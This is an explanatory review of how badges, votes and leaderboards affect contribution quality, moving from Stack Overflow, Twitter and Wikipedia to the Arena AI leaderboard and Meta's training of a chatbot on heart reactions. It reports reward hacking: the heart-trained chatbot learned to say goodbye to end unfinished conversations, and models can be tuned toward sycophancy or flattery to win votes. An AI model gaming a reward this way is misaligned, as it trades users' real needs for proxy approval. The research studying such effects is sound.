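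The results for Investor are harder to interpret. After the badge appeared, questions on which a stranger had offered a bounty got their first answer sooner, while questions without a bounty waited longer. Kusmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez infer that the whole site was slowing down and that the badge reduced the slowdown. But people could also have produced the same figures by moving from ordinary questions to those with bounties, the kind of shift Holmstrom and Milgrom's model describes.

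So Tag Editor probably gave readers explanations of many tags that had none. Nobody measured how well users wrote them.

### Likes and moral outrage

Likes and upvotes depend on what a post contains, so they should protect quality better than a badge that only counts posts, provided that readers like good posts. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) examines something else that readers often like, moral outrage, which the paper defines as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. Earlier research had found that posts expressing moral outrage attract especially many likes and shares.

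The researchers collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. Half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court in 2018, and half about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. To identify tweets that expressed outrage, the researchers used a program that was trained on 26,000 hand-labeled tweets and was about as reliable as expert human raters. They then tested whether the likes and shares a user received for expressing outrage one day predicted how much outrage that user expressed the next day. They adjusted for how much each user tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week, and the feedback their other tweets received.

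Doubling the feedback for outrage was associated with 2–3% more outrage the next day. An example of doubling is a user who averages five likes and shares per tweet and gets ten for an outraged one. Brady and colleagues argue that this small effect can build up over time. It may, but they also found that outrage rose after feedback that was higher than the user's recent average, and a user whose outraged tweets keep getting ten likes and shares has had only one increase. This suggests the feedback would have to keep growing for the effect to continue. However, the link was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, so likes may have influenced these users more when they were new.

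Records like these can't establish that the likes caused the outrage, so Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an invented network, then chose 30 times whether to "post" an outraged tweet or a neutral one, aiming to collect likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes. With each trial, the odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% among people who had seen a neutral feed and by about 4% among people who had seen a mostly outraged feed, many of whom chose outrage from the start.

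In the second experiment, people earned more likes for tweeting in whichever style their feed had shown. Those who earned likes for neutral tweets learned to post them (6% per trial) somewhat faster than others learned to post outraged ones (3%). Approval can therefore move people toward outrage or away from it, depending on what the audience approves of.

The experiments show that people can learn an audience's taste from a few dozen reactions, without anyone telling them the rule. But the participants were choosing between ready-made tweets, and their assigned task was to collect likes, so it is less certain that likes change what people write about matters they care about. Outrage also isn't the same as poor quality, since it can rally people against a real injustice.

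### After a comment is voted down

Many sites also let readers downvote a post, in the hope that its author will improve or leave. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) tested whether downvotes have this effect, using 42 million comments and 140 million votes from four sites: CNN, Breitbart (political news), IGN (gaming) and Allkpop (Korean entertainment).

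People who write bad comments attract bad votes, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the votes with the habits of the writers. The researchers trained a program to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its wording alone, and used the prediction as a measure of the text's quality. They then paired comments with almost identical predicted quality but very different votes. The two writers in a pair also had to have written similar amounts and received similar votes on their past comments. CNN alone supplied 35,640 pairs.

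On all four sites, after a user's comment was badly received, the text of their next three comments was worse. The effect was fairly small, but about as large in new discussions as in the original one. The researchers found no consistent change in quality after a good reception.

Bad votes didn't drive people away, either:

| Reception | Change in how often the author posted |
|---|---|
| Mostly liked | 20% more often |
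| Mostly disliked, relative to the site | 30% more often |
| No votes | 15% less often |

Authors whose comments were poorly received also downvoted other people more in the following week. Readers seem to have held the bad comment against its author. On CNN, the author's later comments in the same discussion got an upvote share 48 percentage points lower than predicted from their wording. Such a score partly reflects what readers think of the author, so it measures the quality of the comment less accurately.

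Cheng and colleagues counted a comment as "disliked" if its share of upvotes put it in the bottom quarter on its site, among comments with at least ten votes. On CNN that meant an upvote share of 73% or less. On Breitbart, where readers rarely downvote, a comment with 96% upvotes could fall into the bottom quarter. Some of these commenters may therefore not have noticed that they were being punished.

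The quality measure is a more serious weakness. The program's predictions had a correlation of only 0.22 with the actual share of upvotes, and explained about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings of 171 comments. Two comments with the same predicted quality could therefore differ in ways that readers noticed but the program didn't measure. For example, an author who was already losing their temper might be voted down and then write worse comments regardless of the votes. Cheng and colleagues doubt that quarrels explain the whole decline, because it carried over to new discussions, where mostly different people were voting. That addresses the concern about running feuds, but an author in a bad mood could still write worse comments in a new discussion.

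Cheng and colleagues found that people posted more after readers upvoted their comments, with no measurable loss of quality. They suggest that ignoring unwanted comments may work better than downvoting them. That is easier on a news site than on Stack Overflow, where a downvote also warns readers that an answer may be wrong.

### Surprise awards on Wikipedia

*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) reports the best evidence for symbolic rewards, a randomized trial with new editors of the German-language Wikipedia. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus screened the newcomers and removed vandals, advertisers and anyone whose edits to articles had all disappeared. She then chose 150 of the remaining 370 or so at random and posted an award called "Edelweiss with Star" on their talk pages, where editors leave each other messages. The award came with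 no money and, since most editors use pseudonyms, no career benefit. The other newcomers received nothing and probably didn't know the award existed.

In the following month, 42% of the recipients were active, compared with 35% of the other newcomers. For edits to articles alone, the figures were 36% and 32%. The recipients were still more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters, although the gap had shrunk to 3 percentage points by the second. The rewards in this trial encouraged newcomers, whereas Restivo and van de Rijt had warned in earlier work that rewards might put off editors who were not yet part of the community.

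Gallus chose not to measure performance by the number of edits. One editor can publish a whole article in a single edit, while another makes ten edits by saving after each spelling correction. Wikipedia asks editors to collect their changes before saving, so an award that made newcomers more conscientious could reduce their edit count. A site that gave a point per edit would reward editors for saving each change separately.

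The trial measured whether people stayed, not how good their work was, but some indirect signs suggest that quality didn't suffer. The award increased the share of editors at every level of activity, including 100 or more article edits in the month. Recipients were also more likely to discuss articles and rules with other editors (19% against 13%). By May 2015, Wikipedia had blocked about 2% of recipients and 3% of the comparison group, so the award doesn't seem to have encouraged troublemakers to stay.

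The design probably helped, because a newcomer who wanted the award had no count to raise. Gallus announced no criteria beyond having started to edit in the previous month, and newcomers received the award after they had done the work. A committee gave two higher levels of the award to selected earlier winners, so some recipients may have worked toward those. Gallus warns against relying too heavily on one surprising result. If a reader had given the idea a 10% chance beforehand, this trial would raise that to about 69%.

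### Do rewards weaken people's own motivation?

Most contributors to these sites started without pay because they liked the work or wanted to help. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a reward can weaken that kind of motivation, so that people do less once the reward stops than if they had never received it.

*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 experiments. In a typical one, people work on an interesting puzzle, some of them for a reward, and the experimenter then leaves them alone to see whether they carry on, which is called free-choice behavior. Rewards for doing the task reduced this behavior by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. With a drop of 0.40, about two-thirds of the unrewarded people carried on more than the average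 rewarded person. Reported interest in the task fell less, by 0.15 and 0.17 for the first two kinds of reward. Positive feedback raised free-choice behavior by 0.33 and reported interest by 0.31, though it did less for children than for college students.

Critics had reached a very different conclusion from much of the same literature. According to Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), Judy Cameron and David Pierce wrote in 1994 that "teachers have no reason to resist implementing incentive systems in the classroom". In *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Cameron, Banko and Pierce later called the idea that rewards are generally harmful a myth and offered a new meta-analysis to resolve the disagreement. These critics hold that the negative effects are limited and easy to prevent in practice.

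In *The undermining effect is a reality after all*, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (1999) responded to earlier criticism by arguing that their opponents had confused having control over whether one gets a reward with feeling that one is acting by choice. A reward is supposed to weaken the feeling of choice. A person can have full control over earning a bonus and still feel controlled by it.

Part of the disagreement is about which results to average. The effects of praise (+0.33) and of rewards for finishing a task (−0.36) nearly cancel, so rewards can look harmless overall even if one kind does damage. Including dull tasks also affects the average, because a reward can't weaken an interest that nobody had. It is therefore better to ask about particular rewards for particular work, and the two sides are closer on that question than the titles of their papers suggest.

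An upvote is much like praise, since it comes after the post and shows the author that somebody found it useful. This fits Jiang's finding that a single unexpected upvote made people more likely to answer again. The Electorate badge, given for 600 votes, is more like a reward for finishing a task, since people know about it in advance, although it isn't a tangible prize like those in many of the experiments. After earning it, the users who had steered most strongly towards it almost stopped voting, dropping below their own usual level. This is consistent with weakened motivation, but they may just have been tired of voting, and we can't tell which without a comparison group.

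### Which designs damage quality

A reward is most likely to damage quality if people earn it for each action, if they know in advance how much they will get, and if nobody checks the work. The points that Yahoo! Answers gave for posting any answer, good or bad, had all of these features. So does a streak counter that accepts one trivial contribution a day, and developers on GitHub made fewer such contributions after the counter was removed. The evidence of actual damage is still weaker than the theory. None of these researchers asked experts to rate the accuracy of people's work before and after a badge, so the argument relies on the multitask model and on signs that effort moved from one task to another.

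A badge for a first attempt at neglected work is less risky, because people earn it with a single action and there is little existing work of that kind to spoil. It probably suits jobs where a mediocre contribution is much better than none, such as describing an obscure tag, and would be a poor way to recruit people for work where mistakes are harmful.

Even when nobody is faking votes, their effect on quality depends on the voters. Upvotes can encourage more contributions at no obvious cost to quality if readers want correct answers and can recognize them, but people can learn to supply outrage if readers prefer it. There is moderate evidence that downvotes make people write worse, though it relies on a rough measure of quality.

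Unannounced awards look safest because nobody can pad their work to earn one. But they can't direct effort, and Gallus notes that they lose their value if they become common. A site that needs tag wikis has to ask for them, and any reward it attaches to that request gives people a reason to inflate the number they write.

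## What votes and rankings measure, and how they are gamed

Votes are harder to inflate than edit counts because they have to come from other people, which is one reason sites treat them as evidence of quality. But a vote only records what one reader thought when they clicked, and even well-meant votes can be misleading.

### Honest votes that mislead

Voters usually see a post's current score, and the score influences them. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, measured this influence on a news site where users vote on each other's comments. They randomly gave some comments an initial upvote and others an initial downvote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. Because the initial votes were random, any later difference in ratings came from those votes rather than from the comments themselves.

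The starting upvote made later readers 32% more likely to rate a comment positively, and it raised final ratings by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct the false downvotes, so most of the lasting errors inflated scores. Stack Overflow's readers also see scores before they vote, but herding may be weaker there because a programmer who has run the code has better evidence than the score.

Ratings can also rise over the years without a matching rise in quality. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation inflation*, trace this to raters' wish not to harm the person they are rating. Suppose most sellers in an online marketplace average 4.8 stars out of 5. Other buyers will read a four-star rating as a warning, so a fairly satisfied buyer who doesn't want to hurt the seller's business gives five. The average goes up, and four stars then looks even worse. The journal publisher's announcement,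 INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?*, describes data from five marketplaces over more than ten years.

In an earlier working paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas and Horton estimated that at least 35–45% of the rise in one marketplace's scores came from raters applying lower standards. Some of the rest came from raters being more satisfied. The marketplace also introduced a new feedback system, which let the researchers test their explanation. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, since it couldn't hurt anyone's business. When it suddenly became public, scores began to inflate.

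Votes also reflect only the readers who choose to vote. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer and it helps 700 of them. If 10% of the people it helped vote it up, and 2% of the others vote it down, the answer gets 70 upvotes and 6 downvotes. Its approval rate is 92%, although it helped only 70% of its readers. The rate would be the same with a million readers who voted this way, so collecting more votes doesn't remove the bias. Stack Overflow's privilege thresholds add to it, because newcomers can vote up well before they can vote down. Companies that count reactions to an assistant have the same problem with users who never click.

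### Vote fraud on Stack Overflow

Some votes aren't judgments of the post at all. Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, searched the forums where users discuss the site's rules for the words "voting ring" and read 1,697 of the posts they found. Users described six kinds of gaming:

- **Voting rings.** Friends, or one person with several accounts, vote for each other's posts.
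- **Bounty gaming.** A user gives a bounty to a friend instead of the best answer, or offers one mainly to attract upvotes to the question.
- **Revenge voting.** After a quarrel, someone votes down a batch of the other person's posts.
- **Badge hunting.** A group arranges votes so that one member qualifies for a badge.
- **Edit gaming.** People make trivial edits because each accepted edit earns 2 points.
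- **Closing rings.** Users act together to get someone's posts closed. Contributors to the forums disagreed about whether these groups were malicious.

Users mentioned voting rings most often, which is unsurprising given the search term. Only 74 of the posts described a kind of gaming, but that doesn't show how common gaming is on Stack Overflow, because the sample consists of discussions about rules, not ordinary votes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues don't give a fraud rate for the whole site, and outsiders would struggle to calculate one because Stack Overflow doesn't publish who voted for whom.

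The researchers therefore looked for indirect signs of fraud. One method searched for closed groups, starting with pairs of users who had each answered at least one of the other's questions. This gave 21,072 people, and the researchers mapped who had answered whom. A standard algorithm then divided this network into groups with many links inside and few outside. The most successful version of the method flagged a group if it had no links to outsiders, its members had given each other at least eight answers, and every answer had arrived within 24 hours. In data from September 2018, it found 37 such groups, with 111 members in total.

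The other method flags individuals whose reputation jumps. It compares each person's gain between two snapshots of the site's data, taken a few months apart, with the average gain among active users. At the middle of three settings, it flagged 7,380 people whose gain was more than 65 times the average.

To check the results, the researchers looked at whether Stack Overflow had ever taken points away from these users by cancelling votes. It had for 73% of those in the closed groups and 86% of a sample of 87 fast risers.

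The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because votes also disappear when a voter closes their account for innocent reasons, and anyone with thousands of votes will probably lose a few that way. If Stack Overflow eventually removes one vote in a thousand, a user with 100 votes has about a 10% chance of having lost any, while a user with 3,000 votes has a 95% chance. Some of the fast risers may therefore simply have been popular. The result for the closed groups is more convincing. Among users with cancelled votes, those in the groups had lost more points than the fast risers (260 against 147), despite having much lower reputations (5,501 points against 19,190 on average).

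Stack Overflow reverses suspicious votes in several ways. An automated process runs every day and cancels votes when one user has voted on many of another user's posts within a short time. It also reverses the votes' effect on the recipient's reputation and adds a "voting corrected" entry to their history. One user lost 1,820 points in a day this way. Because the process doesn't require proof of bad intent, it will also cancel the votes of an admirer who finds one excellent answer and upvotes everything else its author has written. Staff can investigate slower patterns and cancel votes by hand. If the site deletes an account, it normally deletes the account's votes too, although staff may decide to keep them if there are very many.

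The site often acted quickly. In 30 of the 37 closed groups, at least one member had lost points, and in 80% of those 30 the first loss came while the group was still exchanging answers. But every member had lost points in only 54% of the 37 groups. Some people had votes cancelled repeatedly, in one case 78 times, and were still using the site.

Even promptly removing a false upvote may not undo all the damage. If it has already attracted honest upvotes, as false upvotes did in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment, the honest votes remain.

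### From ranking people to ranking models

Rankings give people another reason to care about votes. The contributors whom Goes and colleagues followed contributed less after reaching a rank, but those ranks had fixed thresholds, so one person's promotion didn't affect anyone else's rank. On a leaderboard, people can lose their place because others overtake them. Close rivals therefore can never safely ease off, while someone in 5,000th place has little reason to compete. A leaderboard also gives people a motive to vote down competitors, which a fixed threshold does not.

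AI companies compete on a leaderboard of this kind. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

This design avoids some of the problems with honest votes. Visitors can't see how others voted on the same answers, so those votes can't influence theirs. The scores also can't all inflate together, because each win for one model is a loss for another.

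Arena's voters are a self-selected group. In June 2026 the site counted more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, though some conversations involved only one model and so offered nothing to compare. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the site's users lean toward software developers, and cites a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

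### How votes become a score

If Arena simply counted wins, a model that happened to face weak opponents would look strong. Instead, it uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for estimating strength from paired comparisons. Each AI model, i, has a strength, π_i, and

probability that i beats j = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. If A beats B in 60% of their votes and B beats C in 60% of theirs, strengths of 2.25 for A, 1.5 for B and 1 for C fit both results. The program can also use these strengths to predict that A would beat C 69% of the time (2.25 divided by 3.25), even if no one has ever compared A with C.

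Arena publishes the strengths on a logarithmic scale like the one for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Developers use the same formula, with different units, to train a reward model on people's choices between two answers.

A list of ranks makes small differences between models look much larger than they are. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on the rankings, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on November 23, 2026, with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. With a 7-point lead, Carbon should win about 51% of the votes between them. Against Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1,488 points, it should win about 56%. The models from seventh to tenth place were within 2 points of each other.

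The method assumes that the contest stays the same over time, but Arena's mix of prompts has changed. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. When Arena retires a model, its score still reflects the older mix. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, the researchers withdrew one model halfway through and got a different final ranking than when all four stayed.

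### Private tests and published scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is mainly about unequal treatment of the companies on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues combined several sources of Arena data, covering about 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and could then publish the best version's score. They identified 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

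Choosing the best score is a problem because every score depends partly on luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the difference was within the margin of error, which was about 20 points either way for each copy. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the difference.

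A company could gain from luck alone by entering identical copies of a model and keeping only the best score. If the margin of error is 20 points, the standard error is about 10. On average, the best of two copies would then score about 6 points too high, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20. In the November 2026 ranking, 15 extra points would have brought the model in 22nd place level with the one in seventh. More votes would reduce both the standard error and the gain.

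The two sides disagree about the size of the effect on the real leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in its summary of findings but about 50 points from testing 20 in its detailed account. Arena puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, its operators argue that the paper's result depends entirely on how widely the researchers assumed the versions' scores would vary.

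Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides assume different things about the versions. Arena simulated identical models, so any gain from choosing the highest scorer was luck. Companies usually test versions that differ, so their choice also reflects real differences in how much voters like each one. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between.

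Arena also points out that a score gain due to luck shrinks as new votes come in. If a model gained 11 points by luck over 3,000 votes, another 27,000 votes would reduce that gain to about 1 point. A real difference in appeal would remain, and the operators see no harm in it. The Decoder reports that they said if private testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

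The remaining disputes are partly about definitions. Arena says open models, which anyone can download, account for 40.9% of its data, and that the researchers wrongly put the share at 8.8%. The researchers' figure was 8.9%, and it covers only fully open-source models. They report another 29.7% for models with downloadable weights under more restrictive terms, which brings the total close to Arena's. On private testing, Arena says its policy had been public since March 2024, any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed, and it had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models in 2025. It says larger companies enter more versions because they develop more.

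Private tests provide a company with data as well as scores. Each time a model appears on Arena, its developer can collect the prompt. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all prompts, by Singh and colleagues' estimate. To find out what such data is worth, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena:

| Share of Arena examples | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-style prompts | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge |
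|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on the Arena examples more than doubled the win rate but did not improve the score on the knowledge test. Arena objects that an AI judge, not people, decided the wins, and that it used a fixed set of 500 prompts. Singh and colleagues had already pointed out that rankings on this set have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's own. But a correlation across ordinary models might not hold for a model trained to suit the test. The experiment shows that Arena data helps a model answer Arena's kind of question, at least according to an AI judge. Some of the gain may come from useful practice on the things people really ask, so we can't treat all of it as gaming.

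### Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* reports that Meta advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick. That score ranked Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

But the model on Arena was a version that Meta had labeled "experimental", not the one that people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to human preferences. They published more than 2,000 of its contests, promised to change their rules, and added the public version to the leaderboard. Feedbagel's *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*, a summary of news coverage, reports that the public version placed below OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

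heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules hadn't specifically forbidden customized versions. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmarks. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

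Nobody in these accounts accuses Meta of faking votes. People who didn't know which model they were judging preferred the experimental version's answers. A voting ring's votes, by contrast, contain no information about the post. They also leave traces, such as a closed group of voters or a burst of votes for one person, so a site that finds them can delete them without losing useful information.

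A mistaken vote is harder to deal with because the voter is sincere. Someone might choose the answer with buggy code because they didn't run it. Random mistakes tend to favor neither model and largely cancel out as votes accumulate, but mistakes don't cancel out when many voters share a bias, such as a preference for long and confident answers.

A company can then train its model to appeal to that weakness. Every vote for the model is honest, and the voters don't know each other, so a fraud filter would detect nothing. More votes make the score a more precise measure of how much people like the model, but not a better measure of the model's accuracy. The company doesn't need to know what the weakness is. If it tests 27 versions and keeps the winner, it selects for whatever voters like, which may be clearer explanations or flattery.

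### Adjusting for style

Arena's main response to this problem has been to estimate how much voters like certain features and subtract the effect. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced "style control" for an answer's length and its number of headers, bold phrases and list items. The method adds these features to the Bradley–Terry calculation:

log-odds that A beats B = difference in strength + Σ (weight of feature × difference in feature).

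The program estimates the strengths and the weights together from all the votes. Suppose that, between models of equal strength, an answer twice as long wins 60% of the time. A model that beats its rivals 60% of the time while writing twice as much would be rated no stronger than them, because length alone accounts for its win rate.

The adjustment changed the order of the leading models. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. LMArena's operators later noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, and they introduced a similar adjustment for sentiment.

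Style control can overcorrect, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more useful detail. It also adjusts only for features that somebody has thought to count, so a developer that can no longer gain from bold type still gains from any uncounted feature that voters like. Agreement with a user who is wrong, for example, is much harder to count than headers.

### Arena's rules and measures in 2026

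Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million eight months after it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Some of the companies Arena ranks are therefore also its customers. This is a conflict of interest, though not evidence that Arena has altered any ranking.

Arena's April 2026 rules still allow developers to test several unreleased versions anonymously and receive the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to make all such scores public and to set a fixed limit on the number of versions tested at a time, for example three, but Arena did neither. It also gives developers conversation data from private tests to help them improve their models.

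Arena did adopt other changes. If a developer tests a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the published score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive to correct for the luck in a selected score. It also publishes a list of the models it has retired. Once it starts testing a public model, it completes the test and releases the score.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several corrections for unreliable votes. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns because it considers their choices arbitrary. In May 2026, it began counting votes from direct chats, in which it sometimes replaces the single model a person is talking to with two competing ones. It found that these voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. It now estimates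 both biases and adjusts for them as it does for style.

These corrections deal with mistaken and careless votes. To catch a model that has learned to please voters, Arena needs evidence that doesn't come from their preferences. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking that combines votes with the factual accuracy of the answers. Arena labeled more than 2 million claims from real conversations and gave accuracy a default weight of 25%, which it says is enough to keep an inaccurate model from reaching the top. But visitors see this ranking only if they select it, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*.

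Later that month Arena launched another service, called AutoEvals in its *Product Changelog*. It ranks models using reward models built from millions of users' preferences, so the scores come from predicted votes instead of new ones. A developer who optimizes for these scores can exploit the reward models' errors as well as the voters' weaknesses.

Arena also measures what happens while agents carry out tasks with many steps. A leaderboard that opened in June 2026 uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent produces and whether they express disapproval. In October, Arena added an index of agents' unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive reports that a task is complete.

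Measures of behavior need as much care as votes. Steerability, one of the agent signals, originally counted only whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. Models that made many mistakes therefore had many chances to pass, even though a model that was right the first time earned no credit. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026 to include every turn it can judge.

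## Thumbs-up and heart reactions as a training reward

Arena's votes affect a model only through its developer's choices, but a company with its own chatbot can train directly on its users' reactions. Meta has published a detailed experiment with heart reactions. OpenAI has explained, in less detail, what led to its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Meta's case for learning from users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment with Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot. They argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines express preferences that researchers have defined, and that everyday users may want something else. They claim only that users' reactions are a practical proxy for satisfaction.

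Meta AI users can press and hold a chatbot message to react with a heart. About 0.1% of messages receive one. Han and colleagues tested how well hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down each predicted retention, measured as whether a new user was active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They adjusted for how many prompts and image requests the user made that first day. A 10-percentage-point higher rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds.

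These differences are modest. If half of a group would normally stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 52%. An increase of ten percentage points in hearts is also large when the average is one heart per thousand messages. The link is only a correlation, too. People who already enjoy the chatbot probably give more hearts and also come back more, so persuading someone to give an extra heart might not affect whether they return. The later A/B test did not settle this because it measured hearts, not returning users.

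### Predicting a heart

Han and colleagues next trained a reward model to predict hearts. They used a million of the chatbot's messages, each with up to ten preceding turns of the conversation, and labeled a message 1 if the user had given it a heart and 0 if not. They raised the share of messages with hearts from the natural 0.1% to 10%, because a model trained at the natural rate can be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting a heart.

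Given one message with a heart and one without, the reward model scores the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. The length of a message has little effect on its score. The researchers found the reward model poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely give them a heart. Filtering out such examples barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to correct for the low scores.

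The label 0 is also ambiguous, because it covers users who disliked a message and users who liked it but never react to anything. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem with actions such as copying an answer. A satisfied user may not copy it, and some answers are more likely than others to prompt a reaction. For example, someone who gets the right deadline for a tax form may be happy with the answer but not send a heart. A reward model trained without correcting for this learns which answers invite a click as well as which are good.

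Each heart also applies to a single message, with no second answer for comparison. To see how much this matters, Han and colleagues kept only one answer from each pair in a public dataset and trained a reward model on those answers. Its accuracy at picking the preferred answer was 3% lower than that of a model trained on whole pairs. But the labels came from comparisons between two answers, so the test shows that the single-answer format works but doesn't show that hearts are as informative as annotators' choices.

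The best evidence for the reward model comes from ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The researchers gave each version the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the reward model's predicted chance of a heart. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had seen in A/B tests, so Meta can estimate fairly well before a launch whether a new version will get more hearts. But Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly to earn hearts, and by Goodhart's law this correlation could weaken once it did.

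### Training on predicted hearts

The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The training reward combined the heart predictor with two reward models built from annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one.

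Each of the three objectives had its own prompts. The helpfulness model scored answers to instruction and reasoning prompts, the safety model scored answers to prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and the heart predictor scored answers to prompts from real use. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest score. The usual penalty limited how far the chatbot could drift from its starting point.

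Because the prompts were separate, answers to heart prompts were not scored for helpfulness. The helpfulness training could limit heart-seeking only if its effects carried over to the heart prompts.

Meta then ran an A/B test of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate (A/B test) | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
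| Change in helpfulness score (offline) | n/a | −4% | −16% |
| Unsafe answers on safety prompts (offline) | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1.0 per thousand messages to 1.1 in one case (a 9.7% increase) and 1.28 in the other (28%). The 28% increase is well established, but the 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many.

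The helpfulness figures are the helpfulness reward model's scores for answers to a fixed set of prompts, not ratings by the people in the A/B test. Percentage changes in these scores are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero, so only the differences between them are meaningful. The aggressive version's average fell from 1.53 to 1.28. This is a real loss, but "16%" makes it sound larger than it is, since by the usual formula for turning scores into preferences, annotators would prefer a typical baseline answer to a typical aggressive one about 56% of the time.

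Both heart-trained versions wrote answers about as long as before, but more cheerful and with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues judged the moderate version the better balance.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The aggressive version also learned to end conversations that users had not finished. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?", as the baseline. Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, but one of their samples from that version looks like a mild case. A user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day.

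This happened because users who have got what they came for often thank the chatbot, receive a friendly farewell and put a heart on it. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The help that pleased the user may have come several messages earlier, but the reward model could predict the heart from the farewell. Training on those predictions made farewells more common.

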